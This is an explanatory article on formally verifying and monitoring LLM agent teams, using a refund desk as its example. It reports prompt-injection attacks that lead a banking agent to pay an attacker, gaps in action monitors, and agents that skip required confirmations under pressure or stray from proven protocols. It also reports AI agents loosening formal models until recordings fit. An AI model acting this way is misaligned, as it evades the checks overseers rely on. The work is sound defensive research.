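Here i_t is the acting agent, ŝ_t a summary of the system's state, a_t the action and o_{t+1} its result. The provenance, prov_t, links each claim to its evidence, such as a price to the database lookup that returned it. I_t is the set of contracts that apply to the step. The verdict lists any contracts the step broke, how serious each breach is and how the system responded. A monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows, can therefore identify the first step that went wrong. The framework also searches for small disturbances that make a system break its contracts.

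A step contract checks a single record, for example to confirm that the agent had permission to use a tool. A trace contract checks the whole trace or everything up to the current step. One template for a trace contract, "verify before acting", lets an agent take an action with outside effects only if a verification step took place within the last h steps. The engineers have to choose h with care, and at the refund desk they should also set a time limit, because a two-day wait for a human may count as one step, and someone else may have refunded the order in the meantime.

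Another template detects runs that go nowhere. It uses a measure of the work left, for example:

Φ(s_t) = unresolved subtasks + pending approvals + active retries

The monitor raises an alarm if w steps pass without Φ falling and the run has not ended. Suppose the policy checker asks the email reader for a photo, the email reader asks which photo, and the two keep exchanging questions. One subtask and one approval remain open, so Φ stays at 2 and the monitor raises the alarm after w steps. Winikoff used a similar measure for the rubbish-collecting robot, but he used it to argue in advance that the robot would finish, whereas the monitor checks Φ while the system runs.

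This rule misses some endless loops. If the payment service is down and the payments agent keeps retrying, Φ rises by one when a retry starts and falls by one when the retry fails. Φ alternates between 1 and 2 indefinitely, and the alarm never sounds because Φ keeps falling. A stricter rule would require Φ to reach a new low in every window. Φ is a whole number that cannot go below zero, so it can reach a new low only a limited number of times, and every run must then end or trigger the alarm. The desk also needs an ordinary timer, because agents in a complete deadlock take no steps for the monitor to count.

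Paduraru and colleagues also measure how far unsupported claims spread:

H_rate = unsupported claims / all claims

H_prop = unsupported claims that other steps rely on / all claims

Suppose a case record contains five claims: the order number, the complaint, the price, the delivery date and a statement that the customer attached a photo. If there is no photo, H_rate is 0.2. H_prop is also 0.2 if the policy checker approved the refund because of the photo, and 0 otherwise. The paper takes its claims from the final response, but the refund desk's final response is a short email that may not mention a photo, so the desk's engineers should take claims from the case record too. They must also decide what counts as support. The customer's email is evidence that she reported a cracked kettle, but not proof that the kettle was cracked.

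### Four contracts for the refund desk

The engineers might start with these contracts, whose time and step limits are illustrative:

1. Only the payments agent calls the payment service, and no refund exceeds the price in the order database.
2. Before each payment, the policy checker has approved that amount for that order, using a database lookup from the past hour. If the claims on the order total more than $200, a human has approved the payment too.
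3. No order receives more than one refund.
4. Φ reaches a new low at least once in every 20 steps, unless the case has closed or gone to a human.

The first is a step contract and the others are trace contracts. The third is easy to write in temporal logic, a notation for properties that unfold over time. For an order o:

G(pay_o → ¬X F pay_o)

- pay_o is true at a step in which the payment service refunds order o.
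- G means "at every step of the trace".
- → means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true".
- ¬ means "not".
- X means "there is a next step, and at that step".
- F means "at this step or a later one".

In words, if a step refunds the order, no later step refunds it again. The X is needed because F includes the current step. Without the X, every refund would count as its own repeat, and the contract would forbid all refunds.

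A slightly different formula, G(pay_o → X G ¬pay_o), has the same meaning for infinite traces. But real traces end, and this version wrongly fails any run that ends with a payment, because X requires a next step.

The formula also depends on how pay_o is defined. If pay_o became true only when the desk received a confirmation, the monitor could miss a payment whose confirmation came late, as in the earlier double refund. The engineers should therefore read pay_o from the payment service's ledger. They should also check the contract over the whole history of an order, because two emails about one kettle could produce two traces with one payment in each. Even then, the monitor would report a second payment only after the money had been sent, so the engineers still need to prove that the coordination cannot cause one.

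A desk that refused every claim would satisfy all four contracts. Paduraru and colleagues therefore count contract failures and task failures separately. Doshi and colleagues also write rules that require an action, such as notifying everyone invited to a meeting when its time changes. The shop could add a contract requiring a refund for every approved claim, but it would still have to test whether the policy checker approves the right claims.

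### A requirement that no program can judge

The engineers also want the email reader to pass on everything that matters in a customer's message. *Maat* (2026), a system of contracts for teams of agents, addresses withheld information by checking that an agent has filled in every required field. That check would not have helped the customer who asked the shop to stop using her old email address, because the reader had filled in all the required fields. A new field for contact preferences would solve her problem, but the next customer might mention a court order or a neighbour who takes in parcels. Which details matter depends on what the other agents will do with the case, and nobody can list them all in advance.

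The engineers could instead measure what share of each email appears in the case record. Reid and colleagues warn against measures that miss the quality they are meant to capture, such as counting messages that express agreement to judge how well agents coordinate. An email reader that copied every word would get a perfect score, even if the other agents overlooked the request in a long record. It would also pass a stranger's text to agents that the design tries to shield from such text.

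This requirement therefore needs human judgement and an empirical test. Staff could mark the important points in a sample of past emails. The engineers could then run the desk on those emails and count how often each marked point reached the agent that needed it.

### When a model translates the policy

Engineers can ask a language model to turn a written policy into contracts, but they have to catch its mistakes. In one benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Its output had valid syntax in 96.1% of cases but the right meaning in only 24.8%.

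Results are better with newer models and simpler rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a model wrote 16 rules from an airline's policy in one attempt, and they passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models often succeed when a requirement has a clear trigger, response and time span. They can still struggle with requirements that look simple but leave the relation between events implicit, such as one that involved receiving a message, checking it, detecting an error and eventually correcting it.

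Missing rules are harder to notice than wrong ones. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into an action gate, a component that can block a proposed action before it takes effect. In a test on a retail policy, the gate had no rules for two clauses, one on where a refund should go and one on exchanging an item for the same item. The nine reference rules used to grade the gate also omitted them. When the researchers added both clauses to the reference rules, the measured rate of violations with the gate in place rose from 3.3% to 6.9%, although the gate had not changed.

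*interwhen* (2026) turns a rule about refunds for cancelled orders into a short program that compares the refund's destination with the original payment source. It can also produce a proof that such a program matches a formal specification. A person still has to confirm that the specification matches the written policy, because the proof would not reveal a policy clause missing from the specification.

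Sometimes the policy itself is ambiguous. The shop allows refunds "within 30 days of delivery". If a customer emails on day 29 and the desk is ready to pay on day 31, a translation that counts to the date of the email allows the refund, while one that counts to the date of payment blocks it. Both would pass any test in which the desk pays on the day the email arrives. The shop has not decided which date it means, so a better model cannot settle the question.

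*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) sets two aims for a translation: every relevant requirement should have a rule, and every rule should be faithful to its requirement. The engineers can combine its methods with some from *ToolGuardian* (2026), a system that applies security rules to agents' tools:

1. Number each requirement in the policy and link every contract to a number. A number without a contract is either a gap or a matter for human judgement.
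2. Give each contract to a model that has not seen the policy, and ask it to explain the contract in plain English. "No payment more than 30 days after delivery" would show the shop which reading the translation had chosen.
3. Have someone who did not write the contracts prepare test cases, including claims on days 29, 30 and 31.
4. Change a contract on purpose, for example from 30 days to 31, and rerun the tests. If they all still pass, they would not catch a real mistake of that kind either.
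5. Apply the contracts to recorded runs and compare the verdicts with those of a model that reads the original policy. Agreement is limited evidence, because both may have misread the policy in the same way.

None of these steps would reveal that the shop had written the wrong policy. *PolicyBank* (2026) calls this the gap between a system's stated policy and its true requirements. It cites audits of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, which found that some of the benchmark's expected answers contradicted its policy documents. The shop's staff should therefore review both the rules and the contracts' verdicts on real cases. They may decide, for instance, to pay the customer whose parcel the courier lost.

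## Proving that the coordination cannot go wrong

The engineers have to show that no order of steps at the refund desk leads to a second payment. That order is part of orchestration, which covers which agent runs when and what it passes on. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that orchestration and execution problems make up 22.0% of those practitioners raised, more than any other category. One practitioner described a chain of agents that stopped after the first.

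### Why testing misses these faults

Suppose two agents work at the same time and each takes ten steps. A run can mix their steps in any way that keeps each agent's own steps in order. Each such mixture is called an interleaving. Choosing which 10 of the 20 places belong to one agent fixes the whole interleaving, so the number of possibilities is

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

A third agent with ten steps raises it to about 5.5 trillion.

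If exactly one of the 184,756 interleavings caused a fault, and all were equally likely, 1,000 test runs would have about a 0.5% chance of hitting it. The chance is usually higher because most faults occur in more than one interleaving. But the interleavings are not equally likely. A test copy of the payment service that always answers in 50 milliseconds will produce the same few interleavings repeatedly, and the live service on a busy day may produce others.

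### How two agents can block each other

Many of these faults begin with shared memory. The policy checker looks up an order, sees no refund and starts writing its decision. Before it finishes, the payments agent refunds the same order under another case, so the checker's approval is based on outdated information.

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) measured how often one agent changes a value that another has already read. Across six scenarios modelled on common example code, with 100 runs each, this happened in 90 runs, all in the only scenario where the agents shared a workspace they could all edit. That scenario used one model, GPT-4o, and one way of scheduling the agents, so the 90% rate is specific to that setup. Benchmarks rarely show this kind of fault. *Position* (2026) points out that if a system succeeds 70% of the time, out-of-date reads might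 cause 20 of the 30 percentage points of failure, and the overall score would not reveal it.

The usual protection is a lock, which only one agent can hold at a time. Any other agent that asks for it has to wait. Suppose the engineers put one lock on each order and another on each case record. While the desk is paying a customer, she writes again about her cracked kettle, and the coordinator asks the policy checker to recheck the case.

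The payments agent locks the order first, so that nobody else can refund it, and then needs the case record to write down the receipt. The policy checker locks the case record first, so that the facts stay fixed while it decides, and then needs the order to see whether anyone has refunded it. This can happen:

| Time | Payments agent | Policy checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locks the order | |
| 2 | | Locks the case record |
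| 3 | Asks for the case record and waits | |
| 4 | | Asks for the order and waits |

Neither agent will release its lock until it has the other agent's lock, so both wait forever. If either agent had taken both locks before the other started, there would have been no deadlock.

The example is small enough to check by hand. Each agent works in four steps, taking one lock, taking the other, doing its work and releasing both. The two agents' progress can combine in 25 ways, from neither having started to both having finished. The locks make 8 of these combinations impossible, and exactly one of the remaining 17 is a deadlock.

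To remove the deadlock, the engineers make both agents lock the order before the case record. Whichever agent gets the order can then always get the case record, so the agents can never reach the deadlocked combination. The same rule works for any number of agents and locks if the locks are numbered and every agent takes them only in increasing order. If agents were waiting for each other in a circle, each would be waiting for a lock with a higher number than any it holds. The numbers would then have to keep rising all the way around the circle and back to the starting number, which is impossible.

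Locks make other agents wait, because an agent may hold one for as long as a model takes to write a reply or a human takes to approve a claim. *CoAgent* (2026) describes how current systems avoid the conflict instead. Some run one agent at a time. Others give each agent its own part of the shared data to write to, or give each a copy and merge the copies at the end. Merging wouldn't help with payments, since the money has already left by then. But the desk could handle emails about the same order one at a time with little loss of speed.

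### Whether better models would solve the problem

The engineers could also just tell the agents to coordinate sensibly. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this with the dining philosophers problem. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat.

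In the dining philosophers problem, five agents running on the same model had to act simultaneously, without messages. They deadlocked in 25% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 90% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 13% for agents that picked legal moves at random. A run counted as deadlocked as soon as every fork was taken and nobody could eat, which is somewhat strict because an agent could still have put its fork down.

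Changing the rules had a larger effect than one might expect from changing the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompt that made odd- and even-numbered philosophers reach for opposite sides first reduced deadlocks to 0 in 20 runs, though that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 16%. Three rounds of discussion before each move also reduced deadlocks to 0, but a single round barely helped. Doubling the group to ten philosophers cut deadlocks from 90% to 10%, so results for one group size are a poor guide to another.

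*Multi-agentic Software Development is a Distributed Systems Problem*, an essay by a verification researcher, argues that some of these limits would remain no matter how capable the models became. It relies on a 1985 theorem that if a group's members can fail and its messages can take any length of time, no fixed procedure can guarantee that the remaining members will always reach agreement. Part of the difficulty is that an agent cannot tell whether a silent colleague is slow or has failed, and being more intelligent would not give it that information. The usual workaround is a time limit, but a time limit led to the double refund at the refund desk.

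### Searching every possible run

Model checking can feasibly cover every interleaving because many of them pass through the same states. A state records how far each agent has got, which agent holds each lock and which messages are waiting. Two agents with ten steps each have 184,756 interleavings but only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of progress. A third such agent raises the number of combinations to 1,331. Locks and messages add more states, but a computer can search millions of states.

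The search works like this:

1. Put the starting state on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and work out every step that any agent could take next.
3. Check each state that results. If it breaks a property, print the steps that led there, which form a counterexample.
4. Add any states not seen before to the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

For deadlock, the property is that every reachable state s satisfies

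finished(s), or there is a state s′ with s → s′

In words, either all the agents have finished, or at least one of them can still take a step.

A language model has no fixed rule for what it does next, so step 2 covers every option instead of predicting its choice. Where the policy checker decides on a claim, the formal model allows it to approve the claim, refuse it or pass it to a human, and the search follows all three branches. If no branch leads to a deadlock, the result holds whichever option the language model chooses and however often it chooses it.

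The search catches faults on paths that tests seldom take. Suppose the coordinator waits for either "approved" or "refused", but the checker sends no message when it passes a claim to a human, so the coordinator waits forever. If this happens with 1 claim in 200, a test with 100 claims has a 61% chance of missing it. The search will find it because it follows rare branches as well as common ones. However, it cannot estimate how often the desk would stall, and its result covers only the listed choices. A reply such as "approved, pending a photo" is outside the model, so the software should reject any reply that is not on the list.

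The engineers can now return to the double refund. They add a state in which the payment has gone through but the desk does not know it, and they change the payments agent so that it looks in the payment service's ledger before retrying. This seems safe, but the search could still return the following sequence:

1. The payments agent sends a request, and the network delays it.
2. The agent reaches its time limit, looks in the ledger and finds no payment.
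3. The agent sends a second request.
4. Both requests arrive, and the service pays twice.

A better repair is to put the order number on every request and have the payment service accept only one refund per order number. Retries then cannot cause a second refund, provided that the payment service does reject duplicates. A case number would not be enough, because the coordinator might open two cases for one order.

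That last condition is about real software, so it needs a test. *RECEIPT* (2026) shows how model checking and testing can support each other, using a protocol between an agent and a program it operates. The program may exit between any two steps. Two separate model checkers agreed that the protocol broke five of seven properties without its rules and none with them. The researchers then ran real processes, without a language model, and reproduced four of the seven forbidden orders of events by leaving out the relevant rule.

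*RECEIPT* also confirmed that the rules allowed useful actions, such as replying to a program that was still running, and the refund desk needs the same check.

### TraceFix: letting a model write and repair the protocol

Few engineers know how to write formal models. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, gave the job to a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and used a model checker to find its mistakes. Their pipeline starts from a plain description of a task:

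1. The model lists the agents, the locks and counters they share, and the channels on which they may send messages. Each channel has a fixed set of message labels.
2. It writes each agent's coordination steps in PlusCal, a notation that resembles ordinary pseudocode. A program translates them into TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and transitions.
3. TLC, a model checker for TLA+, searches the reachable states. It looks for deadlocks, for two agents holding the same lock, and for locks still held or messages still unread when the agents have finished.
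4. If TLC finds a violation, the model receives the counterexample and edits the steps, and TLC searches again.
5. Once the protocol passes, each agent's steps go word for word into its prompt. When the agents run, a monitor rejects any message or lock request that the list of channels and locks does not allow.

The researchers wrote 48 tasks, such as sharing laboratory instruments or releasing software. Thirty of the protocols (62.5%) passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. The first attempt passed for 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. The final search for each protocol took less than a minute, though five earlier searches had run out of time. Designing a protocol took about ten minutes and cost $4.33 on average.

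Deadlocks accounted for 20 of the 29 repairs. The nine tasks that used only locks all passed immediately, probably because taking locks in a fixed order is a textbook technique. Problems arose when messages were combined with retries. In one task, seven agents wrote a survey paper, and a data analyst supplied figures to four researchers and then stopped. If a reviewer sent a researcher back to revise, the researcher would ask the analyst for new figures and wait forever for a reply. The reviewer would be waiting for the researcher, and the editor for the reviewer. TLC found this deadlock in a sequence of 97 steps. After two repairs, it searched 7.7 million states without finding a violation.

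These searches are exhaustive only within limits. By default, they allow at most three messages to wait on any channel. Xia and colleagues also tried limits of five and seven on the five hard tasks with the most channels. Four tasks passed at all three settings, and the fifth ran out of time at each one, so the default limit probably hid few errors, at least in these tasks.

### What happened when agents ran the protocols

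Passing the checker did not stop the agents from stalling. A run stalled if it ended in deadlock or in livelock, in which agents keep acting but make no progress. Xia and colleagues simulated all 48 tasks under four arrangements, with two models, three levels of injected faults and three repetitions, or 3,456 runs in all. The results below are for GPT-5-mini, the stronger of the two models.

| Arrangement | Runs that stalled | Runs that met every goal |
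|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompts, with the monitor | 8.8% | 81.5% |
| Protocol in the prompts, without checks on channels and locks | 21.1% | 69.7% |
| A program performs all locking and messaging for the agents | 4.5% | 44.7% |
| Agents talk in a shared chat room, with no protocol | 32.6% | 29.3% |

A separate experiment tested the value of the proof itself by comparing, for each of 15 tasks, a protocol that had passed the checker with one that had failed it, using the same monitor for both. Runs stalled 19 times in 135 (14.1%) with the verified protocols and 42 times in 135 (31.1%) with the unverified ones. Verification more than halved the stalls but did not eliminate them, although a reader might think the proof had excluded this kind of failure.

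The main explanation is that the agents did not follow the sequence of steps that TLC had checked. Each agent read its steps in its prompt and could depart from them, as it could from any other instruction. The monitor restricted which locks and channels each agent could use, but not when it could use them. At the refund desk, for example, the proven protocol requires the policy checker to lock the order before the case record. If the checker locks the case record first, this kind of monitor allows it, because the checker may use both locks. The agents can then reach the deadlock that the engineers had ruled out for the protocol.

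Two other gaps probably contributed. TLC never checked for livelock, because a loop such as a reviewer repeatedly asking for changes can be legitimate. The published stall rates combine livelock with deadlock, so they don't show how many stalls the proof should have prevented. Also, when a search took too long, some repairs simplified the retries in the formal model but not in the running agents, so the proof covered a simpler protocol than the one in use. Verification helped less consistently on the tasks where this had happened.

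In one of the 15 tasks, the faulty protocol allowed a developer to hold the code repository while waiting for the build server, and a testing agent to hold the build server while waiting for the repository. TLC found this deadlock, but it never occurred in nine runs. So few clean runs establish little, since they are consistent with a deadlock rate as high as 28%. Under injected faults, the faulty protocol completed only 71% to 79% of its goals, while the repaired one completed all of them.

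A proof about a protocol may also fail to apply to the agents using it, even when they follow every step. In some auctions, bidding what an item is worth to you is provably the best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* ran such an auction 30 times with each of two models. One model bid its true value every time. The other did so in only 3.3% of trials, although its bids were usually close to that value. The theorem still holds, but it describes what a rational bidder should do, so only a test can show what a particular model does.

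Finally, the formal model may not match the software. Engineers can check this by recording real runs and testing whether the formal model allows each one. *Specula* (2026) automates this comparison and reports that when a recorded run does not fit, AI agents tend to loosen the formal model until it does, sometimes by writing that one run into it. In one case, the repaired model matched the recordings but allowed a late message to delete already committed data. Checking the model against its original safety property exposed the mistake.

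### Making agents keep to the order

The most direct remedy is to have software track where each agent is in its protocol and allow only the steps that come next. Xia and colleagues suggest this as an extension of their monitor. At the refund desk, the software would not give an agent the lock on the case record unless that agent already held the lock on the order.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) does something similar for a single agent. On each turn, the software offers the model only the tools that are allowed at that point. It also checks in advance that every point in the protocol can lead to an ending. In the main test, an airline agent needed an explicit "yes" before changing a booking, and simulated customers told it to "just do it and stop asking". An agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 made unconfirmed changes in 29 of 128 runs when the rule was only in its prompt, and made none when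 the software restricted its tools.

The design guaranteed the count of zero violations, because the same search for a word such as "yes" both unlocked the tools and counted the violations. The search would also accept "yes, but not that one". The 29 runs are better evidence, and they show how easily an agent can skip a required step when a customer pressures it. The restricted agent passed 105 of the 128 runs and the ordinary one 112, a difference that could be due to chance. In most of the runs that only the ordinary agent passed, the restricted agent had given up and transferred the customer to a human.

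*Soteria* (2026) blocks a wrong step and sends the agent a list of the steps available. In a published example, an agent tried to skip a required check and then corrected itself. *XFlow* (2026) applies similar controls to workflows with several agents.

Strict control can also leave work unfinished. In the TraceFix experiments, stalls were fewest when a program handled all locking and messaging, but only 44.7% of those runs met every goal, because the agents could not adapt when a tool failed. The refund desk's protocol therefore needs branches for failures, such as passing the case to a human when the payment service is down.

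### Deriving each agent's program from one workflow

Another approach avoids writing separate programs that might not fit together. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, have the developer write one workflow for the whole group, and their system, ZipperGen, derives each agent's program from it. A message sequence chart is a diagram with a vertical line for each agent and an arrow for each message, with time running downwards. Their language describes such charts in text. In a simplified form, part of the refund desk might look like this:

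```
act  Checker: (approved, amount, reason) = decide(facts)
if approved, decided by Checker:
    msg  Checker(amount) -> Coordinator
    msg  Coordinator(amount) -> Payments
    act  Payments: receipt = refund(amount)
    msg  Payments(receipt) -> Coordinator
else:
    msg  Checker(reason) -> Coordinator
act  Coordinator: write_to_customer()
```

Every "act" line is a step that a language model, a tool or a human can carry out. The workflow fixes the step's inputs and outputs, and the proof assumes nothing about what happens in between. Every "msg" line produces a send in one agent's program and a matching receive in another's, so no agent can wait for a message that no other agent was programmed to send.

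Branches are harder because the policy checker alone decides whether to approve the claim. If it refuses without telling the payments agent, that agent could wait forever for an amount. ZipperGen therefore makes one agent the owner of each decision and adds a message from the owner to every other agent that takes part in either branch. The payments agent's program first waits for this message. If the checker approved the claim, the program receives the amount, makes the refund and sends the receipt. Otherwise, it does nothing more. This removes the fault in which the coordinator waited for an answer on a claim that had gone to a human.

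Bollig and colleagues define a set of programs as deadlock-free if every partial run M can be extended to a complete run M′:

for every partial run M, there is a complete run M′ such that M ⪯ M′

The symbol ⪯ means that each agent's steps in M are the beginning of its steps in M′. The proof is by induction on the structure of the workflow. The difficult case is one piece of work followed by another, because some agents may have started the second while others are still working on the first. The key lemma shows that the agents can always finish the first piece in a way that fits whatever they have already done in the second. The researchers checked all their results in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

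The theorem covers every workflow that passes the language's basic checks, so nobody has to search each workflow's states. But it assumes that loops end, and it does not yet cover model calls that never return. It also covers only the messages between agents, so two agents can still block each other if they lock the same two database rows in opposite orders.

This guarantee does not ensure a correct answer. In a small experiment, language models wrote workflows that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. GPT-4.1 produced an acceptable workflow on all ten attempts, and all ten ran to the end, but only six gave the correct result. The other four misapplied a rule about division by zero.

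### Choosing between the approaches

| | Checking a protocol (TraceFix) | Deriving programs from one workflow (ZipperGen) |
|---|---|---|
| What people must supply | A task description and limits on the size of the search | One workflow, with an owner for each decision |
| What the proof excludes | Deadlock, shared use of an exclusive lock, and leftover locks or messages, within those limits | Deadlock in the messages between agents, with no limit on how many are waiting |
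| Locks on shared data | Included | Outside the proof |
| Endless loops | Not checked | Assumed not to occur |
| What keeps the agents in order | A prompt, which the model may not follow | Ordinary code, which calls the model only inside a sealed box |
| Evidence from running agents | Thousands of simulated runs | A small arithmetic test, with no measured stall rates |

The row about keeping agents in order matters most for the refund desk. It handles nearly every claim the same way, so it loses little if ordinary code decides the order of steps and the models only read emails and judge claims. The engineers could derive that code from a single workflow, but they would still need a model checker for the locks, retries and late confirmations around the payment service. A team whose agents must plan their own work would find a fixed workflow more restrictive and might prefer a checked protocol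 with a stricter monitor.

### What these proofs cannot cover

Even if every agent keeps to a proven protocol, the desk can still fail in ways that the proof does not address:

- The content of a message may be false. If the email reader copies the wrong order number into the case record, every later step can follow the protocol perfectly and refund the wrong order.
- An agent may judge badly. The search treats approval and refusal as equally permissible, which is why its result holds whatever the model chooses, and also why it cannot object to a foolish choice. Monitors for policy violations catch some of these.
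- A tool may not behave as the formal model assumes. The proof against double refunds depends on the payment service rejecting a repeated order number. If the service forgets order numbers after 24 hours, a retry on the following day will pay the customer again.
- Agents may affect each other through a channel that is missing from the model. For instance, the email reader might start leaving advice for the policy checker in a free-text field of the case record, which agents can do without anyone having planned it. The proof covers the declared messages and locks, and a customer's words could reach the policy checker through that field without breaking any of its rules.

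## Checking plans and actions with rules and with other models

A proven protocol still lets through wrong facts and poor judgements, so the engineers add checks that examine plans and actions while the desk is running. Some are rules that a program applies, and others are language models that review an agent's work. Either kind can miss errors or stop good work, so the engineers have to test the checks before release.

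### The action gate

An action gate allows, rewrites or blocks each tool call before it runs. Suppose the email reader writes $400 in the case record for a $40 kettle. The policy checker approves $40, but the payments agent copies the wrong amount:

1. The payments agent proposes a refund of $400. The gate finds a price of $40 in the order database, blocks the call and tells the agent why.
2. The agent rereads the approval and proposes $40.
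3. The gate confirms that the policy checker approved $40 for this order within the past hour, and that the payment service's ledger shows no earlier refund.
4. The gate rewrites the call by adding the order number, so that the payment service can reject a duplicate.
5. The gate allows the call, and the customer receives $40.

The gate could have lowered $400 to $40 itself at the first step. The customer would have received the right amount, but the agents would still have been working from the $400 figure, and the coordinator might have told her to expect $400. It is safer for a gate to rewrite only technical details that no agent relies on.

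### Rules that look back over a run

Steps that are harmless on their own can do harm in combination. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs of a banking agent. In both, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money, all of which it has permission to do. In the ordinary run, it pays a supplier whose account appears in the past transactions. In the other, it follows an attacker's instruction in an email and pays an account that appears only in that email.

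A temporal rule can tell these runs apart:

G(transfer_p → P known_p), for every payee p

- transfer_p is true at a step in which the agent proposes to pay p.
- known_p is true at a step in which a lookup of the account data returns p.
- P means "at this step or an earlier one", and G and → have the same meanings as before.

The gate applies the rule before the transfer runs, so it can stop the payment. The refund desk could use a similar rule to ensure every refund goes to the account that paid for the order.

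The study tested such rules by replaying recordings through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal rules, without running any agent. Most of the recordings came from two collections of attacks. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. In STAC, a series of harmless-looking tool calls ends in a harmful one. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, paying, sending data out or changing a setting. The AgentDojo figures here are for GPT-4o.

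| Recordings | Share that broke at least one rule |
|---|---|
| 483 STAC attacks | 71.8% |
| 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks | 70.1% |
| 123 ordinary AgentDojo runs | 29.3% |

The general rules would interrupt 29.3% of ordinary runs if used as a gate, which would be a nuisance. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues recommend them only for choosing runs that a human should review. The rules fell short because the recordings lacked facts they needed. The monitor software was not the cause, since three other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC attacks. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so nobody can approve anything later. A rule against unapproved payments therefore flags every payment, as a simple list of risky tools would. On the banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs.

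The recordings did contain information that the payee rule could use. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule cut false alarms on the banking tasks from 44% to 24% of ordinary runs, but detection also fell from 79.2% to 70%. Those false-alarm rates are based on only 25 ordinary runs, though the rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 ordinary runs by a range of models.

The refund desk should be able to do better, because its approvals appear in its trace. The study recommends recording twelve fields for every event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval number, session number, state before, state after, and how far to trust the data's origin. The source matters because some text in a trace comes from strangers. A payee should count as known only if the account number came from a lookup the desk itself made. This stricter rule gave the same results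 as a looser one on ordinary recordings, and only a test with an adversary showed that it was more secure.

The replay shows when a warning would have come, but not what an agent would do after a block. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, and in another 17.7% it fired only at that call. In the second group, a gate could still block the call, but a monitor that reads each call after it has run would be too late.

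### Rules about where data can go

Some rules also depend on how systems connect. Suppose the desk copies a customer's new address to a reporting sheet, and an agent later links that sheet to the courier's website. Neither call sends the address to the courier, but the courier can now read it. The shop needs a rule that no chain of open links may lead from a place that holds the address to an outside system. If the shop may share an address once the customer agrees, the rule is also temporal, because the agreement must come before the sharing.

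In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) call such conditions spatial. They prove that no single formula in MonPoly's temporal logic can express this kind of rule for networks of every size, because the formula would have to follow chains of links of any length. Engineers could list every path through a small network, but the list would go out of date as soon as an agent opened a new link. Their gate keeps a map of the current links. It applies each proposed call to a copy of the map, searches the copy for a forbidden connection, and runs the call only if it finds none.

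The test used a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations, with separate checks for place, for order and timing, and for the meaning of text. Each check alone stopped two of nine attacks. Together they stopped all nine when the gate also refused suspected violations. Nine attacks are too few to show a low miss rate, but the combined checks also missed none of the attacks in 400 generated scenarios. The researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, so the results are better evidence that the three checks complement each other than of how many real attacks they would stop.

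The tests also found faults in the gate. It refused all 33 legitimate runs of one type because two parts of the software looked up permissions differently. An audit then found three tools whose effects the gate should have checked but did not. The researchers fixed both faults and added a test that tries a forbidden action with every relevant tool and passes only if the gate refuses each time. The refund desk needs such a test too, because a gate that watches only the payment service will not cover, for example, a tool for issuing store credit that the shop adds later. An approval should also count only if it comes from someone authorized to give it.

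Such rules work poorly when the harm lies in what a text means. The replay study included R-Judge, a set of 571 records in which the unsafe cases often involve a privacy leak or bad advice. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. No rule about tool calls would detect that the email reader had omitted a customer's request, but a language model might if it were given the original email.

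### Why a second check may add little

A model can review work in three main ways. In self-critique, an agent reviews its own work. In separate review, another agent, or a fresh copy of the same model with its own prompt, reviews it. In repeated checking, several reviewers vote, and the agent tries again if too few approve. The idea of a separate reviewer dates from the first popular language-model agents, such as AutoGPT. *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* proposed that fresh copies of a model criticise each plan, and acknowledged that the copies would have their own blind spots.

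Suppose a checker misses 20 errors in every 100. If a second check misses 20% of those, only 4 remain. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Two checks that each miss 20% of errors will both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of them only if the misses are independent. Suppose the checker can never detect 15 of 100 errors, because the case record lacks the relevant fact, and misses 5 of the other 85 by chance. A second check will probably catch those 5 but none of the 15, leaving about 15.3 errors on average. It therefore misses about 76% of the errors that the first check missed, instead of 20%.

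A second check also adds false alarms. If two checks each wrongly reject 5% of sound claims, independently of each other, and either can stop a claim, together they will stop almost 10% of sound claims.

### Whether models can check their own work

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including sudoku, mathematics and science questions. Models checked their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. The study measured the benefit as

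verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. It accepts 63 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so 81% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 11 points. If the checker instead accepts 80% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 2 points, even though it still accepts 90% of the right ones.

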